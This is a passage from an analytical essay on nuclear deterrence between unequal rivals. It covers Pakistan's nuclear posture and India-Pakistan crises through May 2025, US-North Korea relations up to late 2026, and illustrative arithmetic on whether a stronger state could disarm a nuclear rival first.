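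In Narang's theory, a state with a reliable protector chooses the catalytic posture. A state with no protector and a neighbor with a stronger army chooses asymmetric escalation. If a state has no protector but faces no such neighbor, the choice depends on domestic politics. Leaders who distrust their officers keep tight control of the weapons and choose assured retaliation, while those who trust them and can afford it may choose asymmetric escalation. *Posturing for Peace?* (Narang 2009) describes Pakistan's change from a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation in 1998.

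Narang concluded that only an asymmetric escalation posture reliably deters conventional attack. In a discussion of his book (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015, *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17*), Andrew Coe called the statistics its weakest part, because a dangerous neighbour affects both a state's choice of posture and its chance of being attacked. Narang answered that he had controlled for the balance of conventional forces, and that any remaining bias should make the posture look less effective than it is, since the states that adopt it have the most enemies.

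That answer is fair, but the evidence for this posture comes only from Pakistan and France, and France had NATO allies between itself and the Soviet army. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, thought Narang judged the catalytic posture too harshly. Pakistan's catalytic posture didn't stop India from moving troops within its own borders in 1990, but India did not invade.

A threat of early use is believable only if the weapons can be fired quickly, even after an attack has killed the leaders or cut their communications. In *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture*, a 2010 Belfer Center brief, Narang wrote that Pakistan stored its weapons unassembled but could quickly assemble them and pass them to the officers who would use them. He judged that there might be few physical barriers to stop a lower-level commander from firing, and that any electronic locks were probably weak. India therefore had to fear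 a launch by an officer acting without orders as well as one ordered by Pakistan's leaders.

Suppose 20 officers can each fire a weapon, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of firing without orders during a war. The chance that at least one does is about 2%, more than twice the 0.8% that the stronger state would accept, so delegation alone would deter it. But Pakistan and its neighbours would face the same 2% risk in a war that began by mistake.

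Narang also worried about accidents and theft, since weapons are harder to guard on the road than in a vault. Militants who want a bomb would even have a reason to attack India, because the resulting crisis might bring Pakistan's weapons out of storage. In the roundtable, he said that some states understandably choose this posture, but that not every state should.

Yusuf and Zeb, however, write that Pakistan would have to take several preparatory steps before it could use a nuclear weapon, and that there is no public evidence it began taking them in any of the five crises between 2001 and 2025 that they examined. If they are right, the risk in peacetime is small. It would be greater in a serious war, when troops would be handling the weapons in a hurry. Pakistan has also built the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of only 70 kilometres, so its crews would have to bring it close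 to the fighting.

### Pressure that remains possible

Many kinds of pressure do not force a ruler to choose between nuclear war and ruin. Sanctions make a country poorer over years, and a nuclear strike would not make its ruler better off on any particular day. Diplomatic isolation is milder still. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India withdrew its ambassador from Pakistan, halved its embassy staff there and closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft.

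Cyber operations and covert action work partly because the victim is often unsure who is responsible, or prefers not to say. A government can use them to spy, steal, sabotage factories or pay a rival ruler's opponents. Breaking into military networks is riskier, because an intruder who is only reading messages may look like one preparing to cut the leader off from his missiles.

In a proxy war, a state supplies weapons to another party that does the fighting. Sood (2026) notes in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that the United States and Ukraine's other major supporters armed Ukraine but ruled out direct involvement in the war with Russia from the beginning.

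Nuclear states can even fight each other directly over marginal territory. Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) mentions clashes in 2020 on the mountain border between India and China, which killed more than 20 soldiers. Neither side used firearms, and most of the deaths came from blows, falls or cold.

A stronger state can combine these methods and do a great deal of harm. But it can use them safely mainly because the rival's ruler can survive them, and a ruler who can survive sanctions can usually also refuse to disarm. Pressure strong enough to threaten his survival would carry the same nuclear risk as an invasion.

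### The stability-instability paradox

Nuclear weapons may even encourage small wars, an effect called the stability-instability paradox. Starting a border fight is less dangerous if both governments are confident that it won't become a nuclear war.

The political scientist S. Paul Kapur doubts that a low risk of nuclear escalation explains the violence between India and Pakistan. In *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005), he argues that if escalation were unlikely, India could answer every provocation with its larger army, and Pakistan would be foolish to provoke it. On his account, Pakistan can be bold because a full-scale Indian response might well lead to nuclear war. He added in *South Asia's Unstable Nuclear Decade* that the danger draws foreign attention to Pakistan's claim on Kashmir, the region both countries want.

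The two accounts are compatible if the nuclear risk rises with the amount of force used, as in Powell's 2015 model. The weaker side can then accept the risk of raiding a border post, while answering with an invasion would be too dangerous for the stronger side.

### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied heights near Kargil. From there they threatened the road to Ladakh, where Indian troops face China. Pakistan said the intruders were Kashmiri militants. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, says Pakistan used its nuclear weapons as "strategic immunity" while it tried to take territory.

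India attacked uphill and sent in its air force, but ordered its pilots not to cross the Line of Control, and kept to that limit even after losing two aircraft and a helicopter. Narang judged that Indian soldiers died because of this caution. On 30 May Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal", though a spokesman soon denied that he had meant nuclear weapons. In July President Clinton refused to help Pakistan and told it to withdraw. By 26 July India held the heights again.

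Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not let it keep the territory it had taken, but they probably helped keep the war off its side of the line. *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, an article in *International Security*, argues that neither American intervention nor concern about India's image can explain India's restraint. That seems too strong, since Sood reports that Indian officials thought their restraint had brought political benefits, and even China advised a return to the earlier positions. But India did fear escalation. Brajesh Mishra, India's national security adviser in both crises, later said of the 2001–02 standoff that he had been "fairly certain" Pakistan would threaten nuclear use if India crossed the border.

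That standoff also shows that a demand in the middle of the ranking can partly succeed. India mobilised about 800,000 troops and demanded that Pakistan hand over suspects and end anti-Indian militancy for good. Pakistan banned several groups and promised Washington that it would stop infiltration into Indian Kashmir. According to Sood, infiltration and firing across the line fell by 90% within weeks. But the militancy returned, and India used force more freely over the next two decades.

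| Crisis | What set it off | How far India went |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Pakistani troops seize heights near Kargil | Ground and air attacks on its own side of the line |
| 2001–02 | Gunmen attack India's parliament | Mass mobilisation but no invasion |
| 2008 | Gunmen kill more than 160 people in Mumbai | No military retaliation |
| 2016 | Attackers kill 19 soldiers at Uri | Claims raids across the line, which Pakistan denies |
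| 2019 | A car bomb kills at least 40 paramilitaries at Pulwama | An air strike beyond Kashmir, at Balakot |
| 2025 | Gunmen kill 26 tourists at Pahalgam | Missile and drone strikes across Pakistan, including air bases |

### May 2025

After the Pahalgam killings on 22 April 2025, India blamed Pakistan and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty. On 7 May it struck nine sites that it linked to militants. Four were in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, and two of those were deeper in the province than any Indian strike since the 1971 war. India avoided Pakistani military targets to show restraint, but this may have put its aircraft at greater risk, because the air defences it spared could still fire. Clary finds evidence that Pakistan shot down up to four Indian aircraft that day.

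Over the next two nights Pakistan apparently sent waves of drones, and India attacked air-defence radars, including one at Lahore. On the night of 9–10 May Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time. India hit at least 11 military sites, including the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, a little over a kilometre from the headquarters responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. Clary finds no good evidence for rumours that India also struck a nuclear storage site. Indian media reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared its command systems would be attacked next. A misreading like this could cause a limited strike to escalate.

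That morning Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls its nuclear weapons. About three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. American officials, already alarmed by intelligence they had received the day before, pressed both sides to stop. The two militaries agreed a ceasefire that afternoon.

Fewer than 200 people had died, by the Stimson Center paper's estimate. Neither army tried to seize territory, and their ground forces exchanged fire only in Kashmir and along the nearby border. Nuclear fear was only one reason for restraint. Neither air force sent manned aircraft into the other's airspace, which Clary attributes to respect for air defences. India's conventional advantage over Pakistan is far smaller than America's over North Korea, so the case is an imperfect guide to very unequal rivalries.

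What India gained is uncertain. Clary expects the losses to make both countries more cautious for a while, which he thinks was probably India's main aim. Yusuf and Zeb say India did not feel it had met its objectives. Pervaiz's *One Year After Pahalgam* describes how the two countries were still giving competing accounts of the fighting a year later.

India has shown that it can bomb air bases in nuclear-armed Pakistan without provoking a nuclear response, which it did not dare to try in 1999. It has not tested whether it could send in an army without provoking nuclear use. Its leaders will now find it harder to answer the next attack with less force, and they still don't know what would lead Pakistan to use nuclear weapons.

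## The United States and North Korea

Pakistan has about 170 warheads and an economy roughly a tenth the size of India's. North Korea has about a third as many warheads as Pakistan, and the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are almost a thousand times the size of its own. If nuclear weapons protect rulers from much stronger enemies, the effect should be easy to see in Korea. It is also easy to overestimate, because other things protect Kim Jong Un, including some that predate North Korea's nuclear weapons.

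### The imbalance and the arsenal

North Korea has about 26 million people, compared with nearly 400 million in the United States and South Korea together. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put American military spending in 2024 at $997 billion and South Korea's at about $48 billion. The US State Department has estimated that North Korea may spend as much as a quarter of its income on its forces. With an income of $34 billion, that would be $8.5 billion, and the allies would outspend it by about 120 to one. North Korea has roughly 1.3 million soldiers, more than twice as many as South Korea, but much of their equipment dates from the Cold War.

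Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that North Korea had assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough material for at least 90. They think nearly all of these are fairly simple fission weapons and only a few are thermonuclear. SIPRI's estimate has doubled since 2023 (Asia Economy, *President Lee*). Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, gives a range of 60 to 100 weapons and thinks the country can make material for another 7 to 18 each year.

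The estimates differ mainly because outsiders don't know how much uranium North Korea has enriched. An appendix to the SIPRI yearbook puts the stock of highly enriched uranium at between 330 and 1,860 kilograms at the start of 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, so the uranium alone could supply between about a dozen and about 70 weapons. North Korea also has about 40 kilograms of plutonium.

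| Range | Missiles that might carry nuclear warheads | What they could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Hwasong-5 and -6 (Scuds), several versions of the Hwasong-11 | South Korea |
| Medium | Hwasong-7 (Nodong), Hwasong-9, Pukguksong-2 | Japan |
| Intermediate | Hwasong-12 | Guam |
| Intercontinental | Hwasong-15, -17, -18 and -19 | The continental United States |

North Korea also has land-attack cruise missiles, and it has tested submarine-launched missiles that SIPRI does not consider operational. It has never shown that a nuclear-armed missile works from launch to nuclear explosion. The intercontinental missiles it tested between 2017 and 2024 flew almost straight up and came down in nearby seas, so their warheads never had to survive a normal re-entry at full range. Kristensen and Korda find no public evidence that North Korea has an operational nuclear warhead for these missiles. The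 evidence on its short-range missiles is better because Russia has fired them at Ukraine. Ukrainian prosecutors told Reuters in 2024 that about half of the early missiles fired had strayed off course and exploded in the air. Ukrainian officials later reported that their accuracy had improved greatly.

An unreliable missile can still deter. Suppose an invasion has a 20% chance of making Kim fire at an American city, and he has only a 5% chance of hitting it. The invasion then carries a 1% risk of the city being hit, which is more than the 0.8% that the stronger state would accept in the threshold model's starting case. American interceptors and attacks on the launchers before they fired would both lower that risk.

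### From the 1994 crisis to the Hanoi summit

In 1994 the United States wanted North Korea to stop making plutonium. That spring the North began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, and the fuel held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. William Perry, the US defence secretary, had his staff prepare a plan to bomb the site. He and his colleague Ashton Carter later wrote that they were confident they could destroy it without spreading radioactivity, but expected the North to respond by starting a war that would kill thousands of American and tens of thousands of South Korean troops. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas*, commanders expected 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days.

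President Clinton chose to seek UN sanctions and reinforce the American troops in South Korea. North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, where North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, agreed to freeze the country's nuclear program. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea shut down the reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors less suited to making bombs.

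The deal collapsed in 2002, after Washington accused the North of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors and extracted the plutonium from the stored fuel. In 2005 it promised to give up its weapons in exchange for energy and security assurances, but in October 2006 it tested its first bomb, with a yield of probably less than a kiloton. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, and within months the United States was negotiating again. It offered fuel and later took North Korea off its list of states that sponsor terrorism. North Korea disabled parts of Yongbyon and blew up a cooling tower there in 2008. The talks broke down over inspections that winter, and North Korea tested another bomb in 2009.

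By 2017 the United States was demanding complete disarmament, and its threats were much louder. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles that July and its most powerful bomb in September. President Trump threatened "fire and fury", and then told the United Nations that he might have to "totally destroy" the country. His officials discussed a limited strike. The Security Council, with China's and Russia's votes, banned most of the North's exports and capped its fuel imports. In November Kim tested a larger missile and declared his nuclear force complete.

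Kim then stopped testing and began to negotiate. Trump credited his "maximum pressure" campaign, but Kim had also just finished the tests he most needed and could now bargain with a missile that might reach Washington. Both explanations fit the timing, and both could be partly right.

Trump and Kim met in Singapore on 12 June 2018. Trump offered security guarantees, Kim committed in general terms to work toward denuclearisation, and Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea. In Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted its main sanctions. Trump wanted the rest of the programme included and left without a deal. The two met again at the inter-Korean border that June, but working-level talks failed in the autumn. Kim kept his weapons, and most sanctions stayed in place.

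### A goal that governments stop naming

American officials have since become less consistent about what they want. In October 2024, under Joe Biden, the American and South Korean defence ministers called for "delaying" the North's nuclear development and left out denuclearisation, NK News reported. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025 did not mention North Korea at all. *Quick Take* (2025), from the Stimson Center's website 38 North, called this a stark departure from the 2017 and 2022 versions.

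South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, now speaks of a "nuclear-free Korean Peninsula". His officials told reporters that the phrase keeps the old goal but avoids a word that Pyongyang hates. He proposes a freeze first, then reductions, and finally dismantlement. In *South Korea ditches 'denuclearization-first' strategy. What will Pyongyang do next?*, Gong (2026) described this as a move away from making immediate denuclearisation the priority, and reported that experts doubted it would bring the North back to talks.

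China has changed its language more. China and North Korea referred to denuclearisation at all five meetings between Xi Jinping and Kim in 2018 and 2019, but not at their meeting in September 2025, according to Asia News Network's *'Denuclearisation' of Korean Peninsula eclipsed by US-China rivalry*. China left it out again when Xi visited Pyongyang in June 2026. That week, American and South Korean officials deliberately included it. Herald Business' *Seoul and Washington push back against China's tacit acceptance* reported that their Nuclear Consultative Group had named the denuclearisation of North Korea as a shared goal for the first time since it began meeting in 2023.

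But two months later, in August, Trump ordered a cut in joint exercises, said that Kim had 57 "very powerful nuclear weapons", and refused to say whether disarmament was his aim, according to Hankyoreh's *Is Trump about to undo US policy on North Korea's denuclearization?* (2026). Kim's sister, Kim Yo-jong, called the smaller exercises "unworthy of comment" but said the two leaders' relationship was still excellent. North Korea fired about ten short-range missiles the next day. In October the American secretary of state and his South Korean and Japanese counterparts reaffirmed the goal of complete denuclearisation, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korean, US, Japanese FMs reaffirm 'resolute commitment' to complete denuclearization* (2026).

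Trump hoped to see Kim around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, but they did not meet. *Chances of Trump-Kim meeting at APEC grow slim* (Yi, 2026) quotes the South Korean scholar Moon Chung-in, who saw none of the usual preparations, such as an envoy or an agenda, and thought Pyongyang still distrusted Washington after Hanoi. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised talks on nuclear risks in a joint declaration, but *Trump leaves China without meeting North Korea's Kim Jong-un* (Euronews, 2026) notes that the declaration did not mention North Korea.

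Cole (2026), in *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening*, describes the American position as no concessions without full denuclearisation, which is hard to reconcile with the cut in exercises. The North Korea specialist Edward Howell told Cole that Kim will talk only if Washington accepts his country as a nuclear state. According to Park (2026), in *Trump floats Kim summit in China, but experts see no signs*, some South Korean experts fear that this acceptance would lead to a deal that eases sanctions and limits long-range missiles but leaves the North with the short-range ones that can hit South Korea.

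### Who can order a launch

North Korea set out its nuclear strategy in a September 2022 law, partly for foreigners to read. The law gives Kim sole authority over nuclear use and says the weapons are meant to deter an attack and, if deterrence fails, to help repel it. Davenport (2022) points out in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* that the conditions for use are broad enough to permit a first strike. Kim may use nuclear weapons if he judges that a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" is near, or for "taking the initiative in war". These conditions are less specific than the four kinds of disaster that Pakistan's General Kidwai named as grounds for nuclear use, and they exclude very little.

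Another clause covers an attack on the leadership. If enemies endanger the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance. The clause is meant to persuade South Korea that killing Kim would not stop a launch.

There is no public evidence of a machine that would launch North Korea's nuclear weapons "automatically." More likely, officers hold sealed orders to open if they lose contact with Kim. If so, deterrence after Kim's death would depend on those officers, and the allies could try to offer them amnesty. But an officer who has lost contact cannot easily tell whether Kim is dead or a cable has been cut. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, a study from a nuclear disarmament network, concludes that the automatic-strike provisions greatly increase the risk of use by accident or miscalculation.

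In 2026 North Korea put some of this into its constitution. The 2023 text gave Kim command of "all armed forces". The new Article 89 specifically gives him command of the nuclear forces and says he "may" delegate the authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation. The automatic-launch clause is in the 2022 law. Article 89 does not require an automatic strike if someone kills Kim, although IBTimes UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* reported that the constitution now does.

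Analysts disagree about how much of this is new. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) treats the article as North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation and a step toward looser control, which would help launchers that hide in remote areas and lose touch with headquarters. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the article very probably just publicises arrangements that have existed for years. This second reading seems more likely, since nobody could carry out the 2022 clause unless someone other than Kim already had authority to launch. But Kim has spent his career making sure that no officer can act without him, and the institute is right that nobody knows whether he would hand over that authority in a crisis.

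### How each side deters the other

*SCM Joint Statement First Mentions 'End of Kim Jong-un Regime'* (Jang) reports that in November 2022 the US defence secretary warned that any nuclear attack, even with a small battlefield weapon, would lead to "the end of the Kim Jong-un regime". US and South Korean defence ministers still used the phrase in 2024 but reportedly dropped it in November 2025, which Asia Economy linked to hopes of reviving talks. The June 2026 statement restored the commitment to North Korean denuclearisation and reaffirmed that the United States would defend the South with all its forces, including nuclear ones, which Kim presumably still understands as a threat to his regime.

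The allies' threat to end Kim's regime if he starts a nuclear war deters him far less once they invade. In the last section's invented figures, he loses 1,000 if he starts a nuclear war and nothing if both sides hold back, so he has a strong reason not to start one. But if the allies invade, he loses 950 even if he holds fire, so using nuclear weapons adds only 50 to his loss.

Suppose he then fires one weapon to frighten them into a ceasefire that would leave him in power, with a loss of 100. If this works with probability q, his expected loss from firing is 1,000(1 − q) + 100q, which is less than 950 when q exceeds about 5.6%. A cornered ruler could therefore have reason to fire even if he thought the chance of success was only slightly better than about one in 18.

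The allies can deter Kim from using nuclear weapons as long as they do not try to overthrow him, and he can deter them from trying. The American promise to end his regime if he uses nuclear weapons has a weakness. If he used a small one on an air base in South Korea, carrying out the promise would give him every reason to fire the rest, perhaps at the United States, so an American president might hesitate. In a 2025 Asan Institute survey, about three quarters of South Koreans said they wanted their country to have its own bomb, which suggests that many do not want to rely on the president's decision. But Kim would be risking his life if he counted on that hesitation, and Americans would care far more about defeating him after a nuclear attack than they do now.

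### Whether Washington would have held back anyway

Nuclear deterrence could explain why the United States has not invaded North Korea, but so could several factors unrelated to nuclear weapons. North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*, in January 1968 and held 82 crew members for eleven months. In April 1969 it shot down a navy reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 people aboard. The United States considered retaliating both times but did not, even though North Korea then had no nuclear weapons and no prospect of getting any. The United States was also fighting in Vietnam, which gave it another reason to avoid a second war.

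The 1994 crisis is closer to the present case, because the American government had a plan to bomb North Korea and decided against carrying it out. Defense Secretary William Perry was worried about a conventional war, and the commanders' casualty estimates were for such a war. Nuclear weapons may still have influenced the decision, since American intelligence thought the North might already have made one or two bombs.

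North Korea keeps thousands of guns and rocket launchers near the border, and the northern edge of Seoul is about 40 kilometres away. RAND's *North Korean Conventional Artillery* (2020) estimates that an hour's shelling of the capital could kill or injure about 130,000 people, without nuclear or chemical weapons. In a 2012 study for the Nautilus Institute, Roger Cavazos, a retired US Army intelligence officer, expected about 30,000 casualties in a short time if the North aimed at the city, but about 3,000 in the first few minutes if it followed its doctrine and aimed mainly at military targets.

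Cavazos assumed that only the longest-range weapons could reach Seoul, that many shells would fail to explode, and that people would soon take shelter while the allies destroyed the guns. An estimate that assumes most of the guns fire at crowded streets for an hour will be much higher. Even the lower estimates are a terrible toll for a war of choice. Kim evidently still values the guns. In May 2026 he ordered more long-range artillery aimed at Seoul and the American headquarters in South Korea, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

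The United States has tried to destroy the North Korean state once. In October 1950 its forces took Pyongyang and advanced toward the Chinese border, but China, which had no nuclear weapons then, sent an army that drove them back. A 1961 treaty still commits China to help the North against an attack. In 2017 the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* argued that China should stay neutral if the North struck first, but should prevent any American and South Korean attempt to overthrow its government. China also fears a North Korean collapse, which could send refugees across the border and bring American troops up to it. North Korea also signed a treaty with Russia in 2024 and has sent thousands of soldiers to fight for Russia in Ukraine.

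After a victory, South Korea would have to feed and govern 26 million North Koreans, whose average income is about one twenty-eighth of the South's, according to the South Korean central bank. Any North Korean soldiers who kept fighting would make that harder. The United States would also find it hard to fight without South Korea's agreement. In August 2017, as Trump was threatening the North, South Korean President Moon Jae-in said publicly that only South Korea could decide on military action on the peninsula.

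The threshold model can include these explanations even when the nuclear risk is zero. If victory is worth 10, and artillery, a possible Chinese intervention and the occupation raise the losses from a conventional war from 2 to 12, the stronger state is worse off attacking even if it is certain that nobody will use a nuclear weapon. American officials saw the problem roughly this way in 1994.

### What the bomb added

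Nuclear weapons matter more when victory is more valuable. If victory is worth 50 and the war still costs 12, the state gains 38 by attacking a rival without nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear-armed rival, it should hold back if the nuclear risk is above about 3.6%. An American president who expected North Korea to attack sooner or later would place this higher value on victory. Some of Trump's advisers talked this way in 2017, when they questioned whether anyone could deter Kim.

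Washington considered bombing North Korea in 1994 and 2017, mainly because of its nuclear programme. The weapons therefore protected the regime from a danger that the programme had partly created, and the regime was most exposed while it was still building them.

Nuclear weapons also make Kim less dependent on his artillery, which the allies might find a way to silence quickly, and on China, which might decide that he was no longer worth defending. A nuclear attack could also do far more damage than shelling. In a 2017 study for 38 North, Michael Zagurek calculated that 25 warheads fired at Seoul and Tokyo could kill up to about two million people, depending on the warheads' explosive power and how many worked.

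The effect of the intercontinental missiles is harder to show. Han writes that North Korea wants them to complicate and delay an American decision to intervene, so that it can put more pressure on the South. The logic is sound, since a president might risk a war in Korea but not the loss of Los Angeles. But the United States already had 28,500 troops in South Korea, and many American civilians lived there, so a war would have killed Americans even without the missiles. The United States did not invade before 2017, when the missiles could not yet reach its mainland, and it has not invaded since, so the absence of an invasion does not show whether the missiles made a difference.

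The evidence that the bomb changed diplomacy is somewhat better. In 1994 Washington could try to stop North Korea from building an arsenal, but now it has to persuade Kim to give one up. He also has more reason to refuse, having seen the rulers of Iraq and Libya overthrown and the United States and Israel attack Iran in 2026. *A nuclear North Korea requires US and South Korea to rethink strategy* (Reddy, 2026) describes a November 2026 Quincy Institute report, which argues that long-standing American and South Korean assumptions no longer fit a nuclear-armed North.

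### What pressure achieved, and what Kim's threats did not

Pressure on North Korea achieved some things, mostly when Washington combined it with an offer and asked for less than disarmament. The 1994 agreement kept the Yongbyon reactor shut for eight years and stopped work on two much larger reactors, which the North never finished. The CIA estimated in 2002 that the larger reactors could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year. North Korea's entire stock today is about 40 kilograms. The North still pursued a bomb through its enrichment programme, but its arsenal would probably be much larger without the freeze.

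The diplomacy of 2018 brought home three American prisoners and the remains of some soldiers from the Korean War. North Korea launched no intercontinental missiles from the end of 2017 until 2022. Trump gave up some military exercises in return, so North Korea did not simply submit.

Sanctions have hurt North Korea's economy, which the South Korean central bank estimated shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018, when exports fell by more than 80%. Kim's main request in Hanoi was for sanctions relief. But China, which handles nearly all of North Korea's trade apart from what Russia now buys and sells, has never been willing to cut off the oil and food the state depends on. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. North Korea also gets money from hacking. The FBI blamed its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit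 in February 2025, more than 4% of the country's estimated annual income. The economy has grown by over 3% a year for three years in a row.

North Korea has not been able to force many concessions from its enemies either. American troops are still in South Korea, the main UN sanctions are still officially in force, and no American government has formally accepted the North as a nuclear state. In 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors, and an international investigation blamed North Korea. Later that year the North shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong, killing four people. The South didn't invade in response, but it also didn't give up any territory or change the disputed sea border.

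Trump offered the August 2026 cut in exercises to get a meeting, so it was not clearly a success for nuclear threats, and Kim's government dismissed it. Kim might get more by continuing to refuse, since Washington keeps improving its offer, and much of that bargaining power comes from his arsenal. But the arsenal has not brought him any closer to ruling the South, which his grandfather invaded in 1950 to unify the country. The new constitution drops reunification as a goal and describes South Korea as a neighbouring state.

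## Whether a stronger state could disarm its rival first

Kim Jong Un's nuclear weapons protect him only if some of them would survive an American attack and reach their targets. If the United States could destroy them all in the first hours of a war, North Korea would be roughly where it was in 1994, unable to strike Los Angeles. A state that can't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival therefore has a reason to look for a way to disarm it first.

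### Three ways to stop retaliation

In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways a state could disarm a nuclear-armed rival. It can destroy the rival's weapons before they are launched, in a disarming or "splendid" first strike. It can disable nuclear command and control, so that the order to retaliate never reaches the crews. Or it can shoot down whatever the rival fires.

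A stronger state could try to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons, cut the communications that control them, or intercept the missiles after launch, but none of these methods is reliable alone. To destroy the weapons, the attacker has to find all of them, and a mobile launcher may have moved before the bomb lands. Cutting communications leaves the missiles intact, and their crews may already have instructions for that case, as North Korea's 2022 law implies. A method of cutting communications can also stop working without warning. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) cites a report that American eavesdroppers once found a flaw that would have let Washington block Moscow's orders to its missiles, submarines and aircraft. The Soviets apparently fixed it. Interception can begin only once the missiles are in the air, which leaves almost no time to correct a mistake.

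An attacker would combine strikes on launchers, missile defenses, and attacks on command links because each makes the others easier. Destroying launchers leaves fewer missiles for the interceptors to stop, and cutting command links gives aircraft more time to find the launchers that the opening attack missed. The attacker also has to do all this almost simultaneously, because a crew that sees a nearby explosion or loses radio contact can guess that an attack is under way and may fire. Press points out in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that a varied arsenal makes this timing harder, because hunting mobile launchers may take long enough to warn the crews of the other weapons.

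### The arithmetic

Suppose a rival has n launchers with one missile each. The attack destroys each launcher with probability k, and a defence stops each missile that is fired with probability d. If every outcome is independent of the others, the chance that nothing gets through is

(1 − (1 − k)(1 − d))ⁿ.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Share of survivors' missiles stopped | Average number getting through | Chance that none gets through |
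|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 0 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 30 | 99% | 0 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 30 | 95% | 80% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 300 | 95% | 80% | 3 | 5% |
| 10 | 95% | 80% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attack with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher would miss at least one of 30 about four times in five. Adding a mediocre missile defence would raise the chance that nothing gets through to 74%. Raising the strike's effectiveness to 99% would help as much, but might be far harder. If cutting communications also kept half of the surviving crews from firing, the chance that nothing gets through would rise to 86%. Against 300 launchers, the original strike and defence alone would almost always let at least one missile through.

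Even a 74% chance of avoiding a nuclear attack is poor odds for a war of choice. In the threshold model's starting case, the stronger state would accept a 0.8% risk of such an attack, but here the risk would be 26%. To justify that risk, the prize would have to be worth about 355 instead of 10, which is more than a third of the damage from the nuclear attack. To reduce the total risk to 0.8%, the stronger state would have to cut each launcher's chance of landing a missile to about 1 in 3,700.

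These figures are only illustrative, and real failures would not be independent. If failures were completely linked, the attacker would have a 95% chance of destroying all 30 launchers and a 5% chance of destroying none, and the average number of survivors would still be 1.5. Linked failures can therefore make complete success more likely and a failure much worse. They also cap the chance of complete success. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker has overlooked an entire base, it can't have more than a 90% chance of destroying everything, however many bombs it drops on the bases it knows about. A military can practise parts of such an attack but can't rehearse all of it against the real enemy, so a 95% estimate given to a president is a judgement.

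### Better aim and better sensors

Lieber and Press have made the best-known case that disarming strikes are becoming easier. Their Belfer Center brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. They conclude that a plausible attack could eliminate 200 silos.

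That conclusion depends heavily on how many warheads are aimed at each silo. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target, one per silo leaves about 20 of the 200 silos standing. Two per silo leave two standing on average, with only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Three per silo raise that chance to 82%, again if failures are independent. In the past, planners generally stopped at two warheads per silo because one warhead's explosion could ruin the next one's attack. Press says that greater accuracy has largely removed this limit.

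More accurate weapons can also carry smaller warheads. The distance at which an explosion destroys a hard target grows with the cube root of the explosion's power, so an attacker that halves its average miss can use a warhead one-eighth as powerful. The attacker can also explode the warhead in the air, which produces little or no fallout. A president might be more willing to order such an attack than one that would spread radioactive dust over South Korea or China.

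A state can try to protect its weapons by moving them instead of burying them, but the evidence on how well this works is more mixed. Press lists improvements in drones, radar satellites, ground sensors and the computers that process their data. He argues that sceptics tend to test each new sensor alone, whereas a real hunt would combine many sensors with years of watching the enemy's habits. His criticism is reasonable, but outsiders can't check how well the combination works, as Press acknowledges.

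### How the US Navy followed Soviet submarines

The best evidence that a supposedly safe nuclear force can be vulnerable comes from the Cold War. In the late 1960s, Soviet missile submarines had to enter the Atlantic to get within range of the United States, and most of them passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy had placed a network of underwater microphones, called SOSUS, along such routes. Sound moves more slowly at a certain depth than in the water above or below, so it keeps bending back toward that layer and can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. SOSUS gave a submarine's rough position. An American attack submarine or patrol aircraft then located the Soviet boat, and the American submarine might follow it for its whole patrol. According to Long and Green, American submarines collided with boats they were following at least three times in 1970 alone.

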